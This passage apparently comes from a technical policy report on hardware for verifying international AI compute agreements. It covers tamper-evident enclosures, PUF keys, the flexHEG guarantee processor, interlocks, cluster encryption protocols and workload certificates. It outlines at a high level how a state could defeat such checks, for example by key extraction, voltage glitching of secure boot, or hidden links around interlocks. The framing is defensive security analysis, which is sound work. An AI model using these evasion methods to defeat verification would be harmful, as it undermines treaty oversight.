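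The same panel could help against an attacker who builds a replica of the server. The attacker could use the replica to work out how a needle will change the signal, then transmit a second signal that cancels the change. If the panel's settings are random and secret, the attacker can't calculate the right signal. At the most favourable frequencies, random settings reduced the share of missed needles to below 10%. However, the fan test used one carefully chosen setting and the replica test used many random ones, so it isn't clear that one system could have both benefits.

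The experiment was also easier than a real deployment would be. The holes already existed, the measuring instrument was outside the case, and the attacker used only needles. A server with eight accelerators has more fans than a desktop computer, or has coolant flowing through it, so the interference would probably be worse.

### A key made from the wall

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing differences in an object into a secret number. If the object is the enclosure wall, damage to the wall changes the number.

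At the factory, a circuit measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall at many points and derives a key from the results. It uses this derived key to encrypt a secret, such as the chip's signing key, and then discards the derived key. Each time the machine starts, the circuit repeats the measurements, derives the same key and decrypts the secret. If someone has drilled through the wall while the power was off, the measurements will be different and the circuit can't decrypt the secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends investigating these physical unclonable function (PUF) enclosures because they would protect an unpowered chip without a battery.

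Heat and age also change the measurements slightly. The circuit has to tolerate these changes to avoid locking out an honest owner, so it may fail to detect an attacker's hole that has an equally small effect.

Petrie and Aarne list further limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond, so a PUF on its own may be too slow against an attack on a running machine. The key also has to pass through wires and temporary storage before it is used, and an attacker could try to read it there. Designers would need to place these parts where nobody can reach them without first destroying the wall.

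A PUF is also a weak way to disable a chip permanently. The encrypted secret would have to be something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But many chips use the same firmware, so a single employee of the manufacturer could unlock all of them by leaking a copy. This matters less for verification, where the secret can be a signing key that belongs to one chip. A chip that loses its key can no longer sign valid reports, and the Verifier will notice.

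### Tamper responses and false alarms

The flexHEG proposal combines a tamper-responsive enclosure with a guarantee processor, a second processor that checks the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which tampering makes the system erase all secrets on both processors. The response can also blow a large number of microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again. The detection circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a rival who found a software bug might be able to destroy a country's AI chips from abroad.

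Erasing keys protects secrets and prevents forged reports, but the Verifier also needs to know when keys have been erased. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator should regularly send a signal that all is well, and that inspectors should investigate any accelerator that stops sending it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to disable a chip when its enclosure detects tampering. Capacitors that charge during normal use could send a destructive voltage into the chip, and engineers could add these to existing designs. Antifuses are tiny connections inside a chip that start open and close permanently when a high voltage is applied. A chip with thousands or millions of them could be designed to work only while they stay open, but the chipmaker would have to build them in from the start. A more experimental idea is to put a reactive material on the chip's surface that burns when triggered.

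*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reports eight tests of small explosive charges on an older Nvidia GPU. The chip broke apart in about half of them. In the others it came loose, stayed intact or showed no clear damage. The speaker describes the method as suitable for immediate deployment, but also says it requires permits, transport tests, staff training and a protective casing that nobody has yet built and certified. Data-centre technicians handle these machines every day, so immediate deployment does not seem realistic.

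False alarms limit how drastically a device can respond to tampering. Anderson lists vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference as causes, but considers temperature the worst. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C, so a device that destroys its keys when frozen may no longer work when it is delivered. His group bought security modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived.

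Suppose a country has 100,000 enclosed chips, and each enclosure has one false alarm every 100 years on average. If each alarm destroys a chip, the country loses 1,000 chips a year. Replacing them at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s, would cost $30 million a year, or 1% of the cost of all 100,000 chips. The country could probably afford this, but the Prover might also report working chips as dead and keep using them. At the rate assumed for the example training run, 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290 days. The Verifier would therefore need to see the dead chips.

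Erasing keys is cheaper because someone can load new ones after an investigation, but reloading them gives attackers another opportunity. Banks used to divide a master key between two or three officials so that no single person could load it. Anderson found that managers often gave all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save themselves the trouble.

Another approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence of tampering. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype that sorts sensor readings into normal conditions, known attacks and unfamiliar events. It has several levels of response and a way to recover, which reduced false alarms. Because attackers can design inputs to fool the classifier, the researchers also had to develop a countermeasure.

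### What bank hardware shows

Banks have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades in hardware security modules. These small computers have strong metal cases and store cryptographic keys, such as those that protect cash-machine PINs. In early modules, the power to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys.

The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates such modules from level 1 to level 4, based on tests by government-licensed laboratories. IBM engineers had proposed six levels. The standard adopted the lowest three and made the sixth its level 4, which left a large gap between levels 3 and 4. According to Anderson, experts could often break level 3 devices easily, while the best modules withstand all known types of physical attack. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines,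 and knew of no publicly reported break of any of them.

The record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a level 4 enclosure would resist a state. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. A state that had done so would have no reason to publish its method, so the lack of public breaks is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies can do. Manufacturers also reveal little about how their protections work, which limits testing by outsiders. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept an enclosure without examining its design.

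Critics also complained that the standard left out software attacks and some kinds of leaked signals. The IBM 4758 had a level 4 certificate, but Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond still found that they could extract keys from its banking software with sequences of ordinary commands, without touching the case.

Hiding a large training run would be harder than stealing a bank's master key, because the Prover would have to open hundreds of enclosures without leaving a trace, rather than one. The cost of defeating each additional enclosure therefore matters more than whether a state can defeat one, but Petrie and Aarne say this cost is difficult to estimate.

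### Heat, cables and repairs

A bank's security module gives off little enough heat that manufacturers can seal it in a solid block of epoxy. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, from a package that fits in one hand. Its enclosure has to let this heat escape while keeping out tools and probes.

The barrier can sit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it must then be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through it. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with metal foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar protective layer. Alternatively, coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure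 and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall.

Power and data cables require more openings in the enclosure. The chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack are packed closely to keep the cables short, which leaves little room for thick walls.

Technicians would also have to open machines for repairs. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) uses Meta's records to estimate one unexpected failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. At that rate, the example run with 2,900 chips would have about 140 failures in 100 days. Technicians would open fewer machines than that, because Meta did not trace all of its failures to hardware and a restart fixes some of them, but they would still open some every week.

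Anderson calls the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent, because an engineer can disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. A guard who accompanies the engineer rarely understands the work well enough to notice tampering. Makers of security modules responded by moving batteries and other replaceable parts outside the protected core. An AI server can't be divided as neatly, because the accelerators themselves fail. Petrie and Aarne recommend agreeing on maintenance procedures that stop people from using repairs to hide tampering. For example, technicians could replace a faulty tray with a sealed spare and open the faulty one only when both sides are present.

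Prototypes have not yet shown that an enclosure can handle all of this at once. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a demonstration system made from standard parts for under $5,000, but says the system isn't meant to satisfy all of the proposal's security requirements. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. Its recruitment notice (posted by jonathan h) claims that the product prevents changes to AI chips even at the nanometre scale, but cites no independent test.

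### Where to draw the boundary

The barrier can surround anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. The table covers four possible boundaries, using Meta's failure rate and 1,200 watts per accelerator. It excludes heat from other components.

| Boundary | Heat from the accelerators | Average time between failures | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1.2 kW | 5.7 years | Tampering with the chip takes microscopic tools | The server's main processors and their memory stay outside |
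| Tray of 4 accelerators | 4.8 kW | 17 months | Also covers the main processors, their memory and the network cards | Many cables and pipes cross the wall |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | 86 kW | 29 days | Links between the 72 accelerators stay inside | Frequent repairs, and one breach exposes 72 accelerators |
| Building with 2,900 accelerators | 3.5 MW | 17 hours | Works with existing machines | Staff are inside every day |

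A barrier around the accelerator alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, which attacked the memory of the server's main processor. It could still be valuable as an inner layer, because manufacturers could add it early in the supply chain and an attacker would have to bring delicate equipment close to the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) goes further and proposes spreading thousands of independent security blocks through each accelerator, so that defeating one would achieve very little.

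Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. A rack enclosure could use the rack's standard dimensions, and data moving between accelerators inside it would not need to be encrypted against outsiders. But at Meta's rate, a rack would have more than 60 failures in five years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the first few failures don't require opening the enclosure. Spares would work better in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between others. Even in the NVL72, spares would be enough only if a restart fixed most failures.

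When the boundary is the building's walls, security relies mainly on guards and access rules. In Cankaya's system, these ensure that people install and wire the equipment correctly, and nobody has to examine the inside of a chip. This is the easiest boundary to set up around existing machines, but it depends on controlling everyone who enters. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* assumes that the Prover can't get signals out of the building by radio, through the power lines or by varying the heat output, and leaves the physical monitoring needed to ensure this to others.

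For the example agreement, sealed trays inside a jointly guarded building look like the best compromise. The tray encloses the memory that TEE.fail exploited, and it needs to be opened much less often than a rack. The guards would make it difficult to tamper with hundreds of trays, and the seals would record at least some of the tampering the guards missed.

### How many enclosures to inspect

Suppose the Prover has tampered with a fraction *f* of its enclosures and inspectors choose *n* at random. Each choice misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one altered enclosure is

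*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If the Prover has tampered with 1% of the enclosures, 300 inspections find at least one about 95% of the time. If it has tampered with 0.1%, 300 inspections find one only about 26% of the time, and inspectors need about 3,000 to reach 95%.

How small *f* can be depends on what the Prover wants to do. To perform 10²⁵ FLOP within a year at the rate assumed earlier, it needs about 800 chips. If it owns 100,000 chips, that is 0.8% of them, and inspectors must check about 380 enclosures for a 95% chance of catching it. If it owns a million, 800 chips are 0.08%, and inspectors must check about 3,800. The number of inspections therefore grows with the Prover's total stock of chips, even if the forbidden run stays the same size. The result is similar for trays, because a Prover with 100,000 chips has 25,000 trays, and 800 chips fill 200 of them, which is also 0.8%.

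Random inspection is much less useful for protecting secrets. An attacker who wants to copy a model's weights may need to open only one enclosure, and inspecting 300 of 100,000 enclosures would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

These figures all hold only if an inspector who examines an altered enclosure recognises the tampering. If inspectors recognise it with probability *r*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *rf*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1% and *r* at 25%, 300 inspections have about a 53% chance of detecting tampering at least once, instead of 95%, and inspectors need about 1,200 inspections to get back to 95%. Inspectors who wrongly suspected 1% of intact enclosures would also make about three false accusations in every 300 inspections.

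Nobody has good figures for *r* on AI hardware. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) worry in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, that recent papers proposing new ways to detect tampering rarely discuss errors in implementing them. The two states could estimate *r* by having a test team alter some enclosures and mix them with intact ones, without telling the inspectors which are which. This would measure how well inspectors detect the tampering methods the test team knows, but a Prover might have spent years developing a different method in secret.

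## A separate processor that checks the AI chip

A seal can show that nobody has opened an AI chip's enclosure, but not that the chip's reports are true. Manufacturers design AI chips for speed, change them with every generation and keep most of the details secret. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) identifies only one open-source component in Nvidia's system. A Verifier that accepts such a chip's reports about its work is trusting a design it can't inspect.

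Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would use a second, much simpler processor to check the AI chip. This guarantee processor would sit in the same secure enclosure as the chip, monitor its work and compare it with agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how the device would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. In the example agreement, the device might sign a claim that a certain model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, without revealing the code or weights to the Verifier.

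David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, had the original idea. He set it out with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of a series that the British research-funding agency ARIA commissioned.

In Dalrymple's original version, the device would enforce rules that several governments had agreed on, without sending information to anyone. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a short memo, predicted that this would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

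By 2025 the four researchers thought this was probably infeasible, at least for early devices. Some rules concern intent, which a chip can't measure. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Governments would also have to trust that the software and the enclosure were almost flawless before either had been widely used. Inspectors would therefore need to visit some of the devices, which requires a list of their owners and locations. The 2025 version can still block forbidden work, but it can also just produce evidence, which is all the example agreement needs.

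The guarantee processor can be far slower than the chip it checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to repeat the work of one of the 192 identical computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could recompute a sample of the results. It also needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and circuits for encryption. Such a small processor doesn't have to contain trade secrets, so its designers could publish the whole design and engineers from both states could examine it.

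### What the guarantee processor can measure

How much the Verifier can trust a measurement depends on where the device takes it and what it passes through on the way. An attacker can easily interfere with a sensor outside the enclosure, and a measurement from the AI chip is only as reliable as the chip itself.

Performance counters are circuits in the accelerator that count events such as arithmetic operations and memory accesses. They are the most direct measure of FLOP. But they are part of the chip being checked, so a Prover who had altered the chip's circuits or firmware could make them undercount.

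The guarantee processor could instead read the instructions that the server sends to the accelerator. These are short programs called kernels, each for an operation such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The kernels show how much arithmetic the accelerator should have done. Petrie and Aarne point out that they are good evidence of what the accelerator did only if it can be trusted to run them.

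Access to the accelerator's memory would reveal much more, including the model's weights. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read this memory directly. However, the data passes through several components on the way, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to replace it with false data. Nvidia's confidential mode also currently blocks direct access, so a server couldn't use both without changes to Nvidia's system.

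Memory contents also change quickly. At 128 gigabytes a second, copying the 80 gigabytes in an H100 would take more than half a second. In that time the chip could move nearly 2 terabytes in and out of the same memory, so unless the work paused, the copy would mix older and newer contents. A guarantee processor would probably have to read small samples at carefully chosen moments.

Network traffic is the best evidence that many chips are working on the same job. An accelerator in a large training run does much the same matrix multiplications as one working alone, but the results that accelerators exchange show how their work fits together. If this traffic passes through the guarantee processor, the Verifier doesn't have to rely on the accelerator to report it.

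Power use gives less information about the work but is difficult to falsify without altering the hardware. It might show whether a chip is training or serving a model, or that a supposedly idle chip is busy. The Leiden computer science institute LIACS measures the power use of individual GPUs with PowerSensor3, an open-source device that intercepts their supply cables. GPUs also draw power through their motherboard slots, so the researchers had to modify the adapter cards in those slots. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes another direct measuring system, built to get around the limits of manufacturers' sensors. Both groups were measuring power to save energy, in settings where nobody was trying to deceive the meters.

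Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several sources. For example, a Prover who kept some kernels out of the record would still have to explain the power those kernels used.

### The interlock

An interlock is a component on the accelerator's main data path. In the full design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through it. When encrypted data arrives from another machine, the interlock decrypts it and holds it briefly in a small buffer. The guarantee processor reads some or all of the buffer and records the data needed for its checks, and the data continues to the accelerator. Outgoing data also goes through the buffer, and the interlock encrypts it before it leaves the enclosure.

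The 2024 memo describes an interlock that also controls the chip, so the accelerator can't load any instructions until they have passed through the checking processor. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the proposal, Dalrymple (2025) likewise wants the device to block code it hasn't checked and approved. An interlock that only keeps records would be enough for the example agreement.

An interlock's designers need to know little about the inside of the accelerator, so the manufacturer can keep more of its secrets and engineers can adapt the interlock to a new chip more quickly. This would be useful in an agreement that covers both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

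The interlock's main disadvantage is that it has to keep up with the data. A slow interlock delays the accelerator, and operators may have to replace the interlock when they install a faster network. A power meter has neither problem. Petrie and Aarne suggest an easier version in which other hardware does the encryption and the guarantee processor only reads the buffer.

The interlock's location determines how fast it must be. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its high-bandwidth memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVLink, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the network cards and the rest of the server. An interlock next to the memory would have access to the most data, but it would need to handle more than twenty times as much as one on PCIe.

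Military suppliers already sell something similar for other processors. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Helios Secure Processor IP* advertises a circuit that sits between a processor and its memory controller and encrypts and authenticates every read and write. The company says other defence programmes have used it, but doesn't claim it is fast enough for an AI accelerator.

An interlock is also useless if the Prover can send data around it. Petrie and Aarne list one such attack, in which a Prover connects supposedly separate clusters with hidden devices. Even without hidden devices, an interlock on the network cards of an NVL72 rack would miss data that travels over the links within the rack or over the separate storage network. The Prover could use the storage network to pass weights between racks, so that network would need its own interlock.

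The links within the rack are a smaller gap. At the rate assumed for the example training run, 72 accelerators would need about 11 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Newer chips are faster, but one rack would still take years. If manufacturers linked ten times as many chips this way, the same work would take about 13 months at the assumed rate, and the gap would become serious.

### Where to put the guarantee processor

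The guarantee processor could be a new component or an existing one with new firmware. The table compares five locations for it. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and a chiplet is a smaller die in the same package.

| Location | What it could read | Security | Adding it to existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip's die | Instructions, memory and the chip's internal state | Highest, because signals stay inside the silicon | New circuits need a new chip; existing cores would need only new firmware |
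| Chiplet beside the AI chip | Data passing between the AI chip and its surroundings | High, because an attacker has to open the package | Needs a new package |
| In high-bandwidth memory | Weights and intermediate results | High, for the same reason | Needs new memory |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and perhaps accelerator memory | Good for network traffic, weaker for memory | Operators can replace or perhaps reprogram the card |
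| Management module | Power use, and perhaps accelerator memory | Lower, because the main data path doesn't pass through it | Easiest |

A guarantee processor is hardest to leave out when it is built into the AI chip's own die, because the factory then makes both together. If it were a separate chip, a Prover could divert some accelerators before anyone fitted the guarantee processors. Dalrymple says the original design had a separate chip only because the plan was to demonstrate the idea with an existing Nvidia processor. He thinks a future AI chip could have an isolated area for the guarantee processor, much as Intel puts its Management Engine, a small control processor, on the same die as its main processor. But the manufacturer would have to cooperate, and a new design takes years to bring into use.

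Existing chips may contain suitable processors. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU. Some of them run its GPU System Processor, which can reach everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. A firmware update could turn one of these into a guarantee processor without new hardware. However, Nvidia would have to write or at least sign the firmware. A rival government would then find it difficult to confirm that a proprietary chip was running it correctly, which is the problem flexHEG was meant to solve.

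The Prover might also be able to replace the firmware. One known attack disturbs the chip's supply voltage just as secure boot checks the firmware's signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept altered code. A common defence is to repeat the check and look for inconsistent results.

High-bandwidth memory would be a good place for a guarantee processor if it could run programs, but it now has little or no ability to do so. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add circuits that do some calculations inside the memory. These circuits could also copy the memory's contents for inspectors or recheck some of the accelerator's results. All leading accelerators use this memory, so one design could work with chips from several companies.

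Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising option for a group that doesn't control chip design. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card handles up to 800 gigabits a second and already has encryption circuits and programmable processors. Amazon puts its own network cards in NVL72 racks, which shows that another manufacturer's card can replace Nvidia's. Amazon also uses network cards as a security boundary in its Nitro system, which separates cloud customers' virtual machines from each other. But the largest cloud companies have built their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, which would be expensive to replace.

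The network card also suits the sealed trays suggested earlier for the example agreement, because their enclosures would protect the interlocks and the interlocks' connections to the accelerators.

The management module is a small plug-in board that monitors and controls the server. Operators can replace it without changing the motherboard, and it already receives power readings. A flexHEG version would disrupt the server less than a new network card would, but an attacker could more easily feed it false data.

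*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that an early system might combine the Confidential Computing features of existing chips with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers. This is probably the quickest to build of the designs that include an interlock, but the Verifier would partly depend on the AI chip's own security for anything that happens inside the server.

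### Admitting machines to a cluster

A guarantee processor that monitors only its own accelerator can't determine whether 2,900 accelerators are training one model or 2,900 different ones. The processors have to exchange information securely, and each has to verify the identity of the machines it communicates with. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol for forming an encrypted cluster.

The protocol uses two kinds of encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key for both steps and is much faster. The protocol uses public keys to distribute symmetric keys, and symmetric keys to protect the work itself. For the 2,900-chip training run, it would go as follows:

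1. The Prover declares which machines will send data to which others. Each machine has a unique identity number.
2. Each guarantee processor goes through the declaration and lists the machines to which its own machine will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys. It can request them from an outside authority, which also returns a signed approval, or look them up in a table stored on the device.
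4. It generates a random symmetric key, called a session key, and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it has received. It can also check that the senders have approval.
7. It loads the accepted keys into the circuit that decrypts incoming data.

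A machine outside the declared cluster doesn't receive a session key, so it can't read the traffic even if someone plugs it into the network. The Verifier can therefore limit a job to a known set of machines without seeing the data.

The choice in step 3 affects how much the Verifier learns. If the processors have to contact an outside authority, the Verifier finds out about a 2,900-chip cluster before the chips start work, and the authority can set limits on time or bandwidth. A table on the device reveals less, but both states have to trust the table. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the factories publish its own list of public keys, so that others can compare the lists.

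Each machine uses one session key for everything it sends, because training often involves sending the same data to many recipients. A separate key for every pair of sender and recipient could mean about 8.4 million keys in a cluster of 2,900 machines. But because recipients share the sender's key, an attacker who breaks into one machine gets the session keys of every machine that sends to it, and can read their traffic or forge messages from them. To make forgery harder, senders could occasionally use their private keys, which the recipients don't have, to sign a hash of what they had sent.

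Some network switches speed up training by combining results from many accelerators as the data passes through, which they can't do if the data is encrypted. These switches would need their own guarantee processors so that they could decrypt the data, combine it and encrypt the result.

The protocol also depends on the private keys staying secret. A Prover who extracted one, as TEE.fail did with attestation keys, could give an unmonitored machine the identity of a monitored one. A register of identities would reveal the duplicate if both machines joined the same cluster, but not if the Prover had secretly taken the original out of use.

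### What encryption would cost

An interlock that encrypts everything has to do a lot of arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte for AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. AES-GCM is a standard method that encrypts data and adds a tag showing whether anyone has altered it. The encryption takes 14 rounds of about four operations, or roughly 50 operations per byte, and the tag adds about half as much again.

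An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations a second. For a connection that carries *B* bytes a second, encryption would therefore need a share of that capacity equal to

75*B* / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Traffic to encrypt | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

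Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth, but their result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second.

The percentages are a rough guide to the extra computing power, energy or board space that encryption would require. Purpose-built circuits could need less. Petrie and Aarne also guess that AI developers would accept 1–2% extra cost normally, 5% to comply with regulations and 20% with strong support from leaders. If the cost rises in line with the computing power, encrypting PCIe traffic would be easy to accept, encrypting NVLink traffic would be reasonable under a binding agreement, and encrypting all memory traffic would need strong political support.

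The estimate covers arithmetic but not delay. A well-designed circuit need not slow the data much, because it can do much of the calculation before the data arrives. But encrypted links in current products slowed training in Asad and Grunseid's tests, so a real interlock could be slower than the table suggests.

If an interlock couldn't keep up with the traffic, it could check a random sample. The sending and receiving processors would share a secret random number that determined which blocks of data carried a real authentication tag. The other blocks would carry fake tags, so that an attacker couldn't tell which tags were real. The receiving processor would check a random selection of the real tags.

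If it checked one block in 1,000, a Prover who altered 5,000 blocks would have a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.007. But a Prover who altered a single block would escape 99.9% of the time. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest always authenticating the most important messages, such as those that report FLOP totals. This method doesn't encrypt the data, so it would suit only networks where both sides could rule out eavesdropping by other means.

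### What has been built

The August 2024 memo predicted that a coordinated effort would produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated parts of the design on a standard technology readiness scale, with a colour code for levels 2 to 6. The goal was to get every part to level 7 or higher.

The flexHEG reports describe more modest prototypes. The low-cost demonstration system from 2024 wasn't meant to be fully secure. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that takes detailed power measurements from outside the accelerator. They gave no test results and didn't name its maker, so their account isn't evidence that such a device can recognise forbidden work.

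Many of the parts exist as products for other purposes. Network cards can encrypt traffic at high speed, and open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could provide a starting point for the guarantee processor. But in the flexHEG reports, the interlock for an AI accelerator, the protocol for forming clusters and the checking processor inside high-bandwidth memory are only designs.

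The American think tank IFP has called for a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop the technology in the open. The programme's first target is a prototype at technology readiness level 5 or 6, which means showing that the system works in a realistic environment. The proposal cites the 2025 flexHEG reports, so a mature prototype was still a goal after they came out. IFP doubts that companies will build one in time without public support, because no single part of the industry has the necessary skills, resources and incentives.

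Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with a programmable network card attached to a leading accelerator and leaving security until later. Researchers would run ordinary AI workloads and record exactly when each kernel runs and when memory changes. They would need this information to design the checks, because a guarantee processor that reads memory at the wrong moment could miss a false declaration or reject a true one.

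## Proving what a workload was

Attestation and guarantee processors can give the Verifier evidence of which software a machine has loaded. But under the example agreement, the Verifier needs to know whether a particular training run produced a particular model, and how many FLOP it took. The same approved program can train a model on a thousand documents or on much of the internet, so the Verifier can't determine either from a hash of the program.

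Hashes of loaded software also reveal little about how a machine uses it. A GPU application typically comes with several kernels, and the main processor decides which one to launch and on how many threads. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that GPU attestation checks kernels only when they are loaded. An attacker can launch one legitimate kernel in place of another, or change the number of threads, and every hash will still match. Their own system records each launch and traces the kernel's path through its code. But they have tried it only on a small embedded board, and it depends on the operating system and drivers being trustworthy, which a Verifier can't take for granted on the Prover's machines.

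### What a workload certificate has to tie together

A workload certificate is a signed record of the code, data and model that produced a result. For a training run, it would need to contain at least:

- a hash of the code and its settings
- a hash of the training data
- a hash of the starting model, or a statement that training began from random weights
- a hash of the finished model
- the start and finish times, and the identities of the chips

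A Prover could exploit a certificate that omitted the starting model, the times or the chip identities. Without the starting model, a Prover could train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, use it as the starting point for a second run of the same size, and declare two separate runs below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If the certificate includes the starting model, the Verifier can match its hash to the result of the earlier run and add the compute from both runs. The times and chip identities stop the Prover from using the same hours of computing to account for two jobs.

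Baker and colleagues suggest similar certificates for a model's outputs, which would record that a specific model produced a specific text from a specific input. The example agreement needs these too, because the deployed model must be the one that passed the safety tests.

In principle, the chip's signature could be replaced by a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that producing such proofs makes running a model several orders of magnitude slower. If training slowed down a thousandfold, a 100-day training run would take 274 years.

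### A working prototype

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces records of this kind using Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100. The system covers preparing data, training, fine-tuning, compressing and testing a model, and chatting with it.

Someone requests one of these operations and supplies the inputs and a random number. The server saves the inputs to an ordinary disk. Software inside the protected virtual machine reads and hashes them, runs the operation on the processor and GPU, and hashes the outputs. The software then adds the GPU's attestation report, and Intel's hardware signs the combined record. The Verifier can later check this record without seeing the data or the weights, by comparing the hashes with reference values from an authority it trusts.

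Large datasets complicate the hashing. The Pile, a public collection of training text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes and often won't fit in memory. If the data stays on disk, the Prover can alter it after the software has hashed it, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the training program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary hash of a whole file depends on the order. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which combines the hashes of the individual records:

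*M* = H(*r*₁) ⊕ H(*r*₂) ⊕ … ⊕ H(*r*ₙ),

where ⊕ stands for an operation that gives the same result in any order. Addition has this property. If three records had hashes of 5, 9 and 2, they would add up to 16 whichever came first. Real hashes are much longer, and the designers of a multiset hash choose the operation so that nobody can feasibly find a different collection with the same result.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. They aimed for low overhead compared with ordinary Confidential Computing, so this probably comes on top of the slowdowns that Asad and Grunseid measured. An 11% overhead on top of their 13% worst case for ordinary training would extend the 100-day run to about 125 days.

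The researchers also used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to confirm that their protocol gives the intended guarantees. The analysis covers a Prover who controls the server's software, but not one who taps the memory, swaps the GPU or exploits side channels. A Prover who had stolen an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, could therefore still sign false records. The design is also built around a single protected virtual machine, whereas the example run would need to combine records from hundreds of them.

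### Finding missing certificates

A Prover with a genuine certificate for every declared job can still cheat by running a forbidden job and either not making a certificate for it or deleting the certificate afterwards. PAL\*M doesn't prevent this, because it produces a record only when someone requests one. Baker and colleagues therefore want certificates to be comprehensive as well as authentic.

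They would rely on permanent secure boot, so the chip starts only with system software that makes a certificate for every job. Protected storage on the chip or licences that expire could help reveal whether someone had disabled it.

If each certificate had a number and included the hash of the previous one, the Verifier could detect deletions. If the Prover removed certificate 57, certificate 58 would still contain its hash. The Prover could still withhold the most recent certificates, so each chip would have to report at fixed intervals and make certificates for its idle time. The Verifier could then check that a chip's certificates covered the whole year.

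Even short gaps in a large fleet's records matter. At the rate assumed for the example run, 100,000 chips working together could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days, so a Verifier who accepted three missing days a year as maintenance would leave enough time for a forbidden run. Maintenance therefore needs its own records, preferably with evidence that the chips were switched off.

### Four ways to check a declaration

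A guarantee processor could check the work without relying on the AI chip's own software. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to do this.

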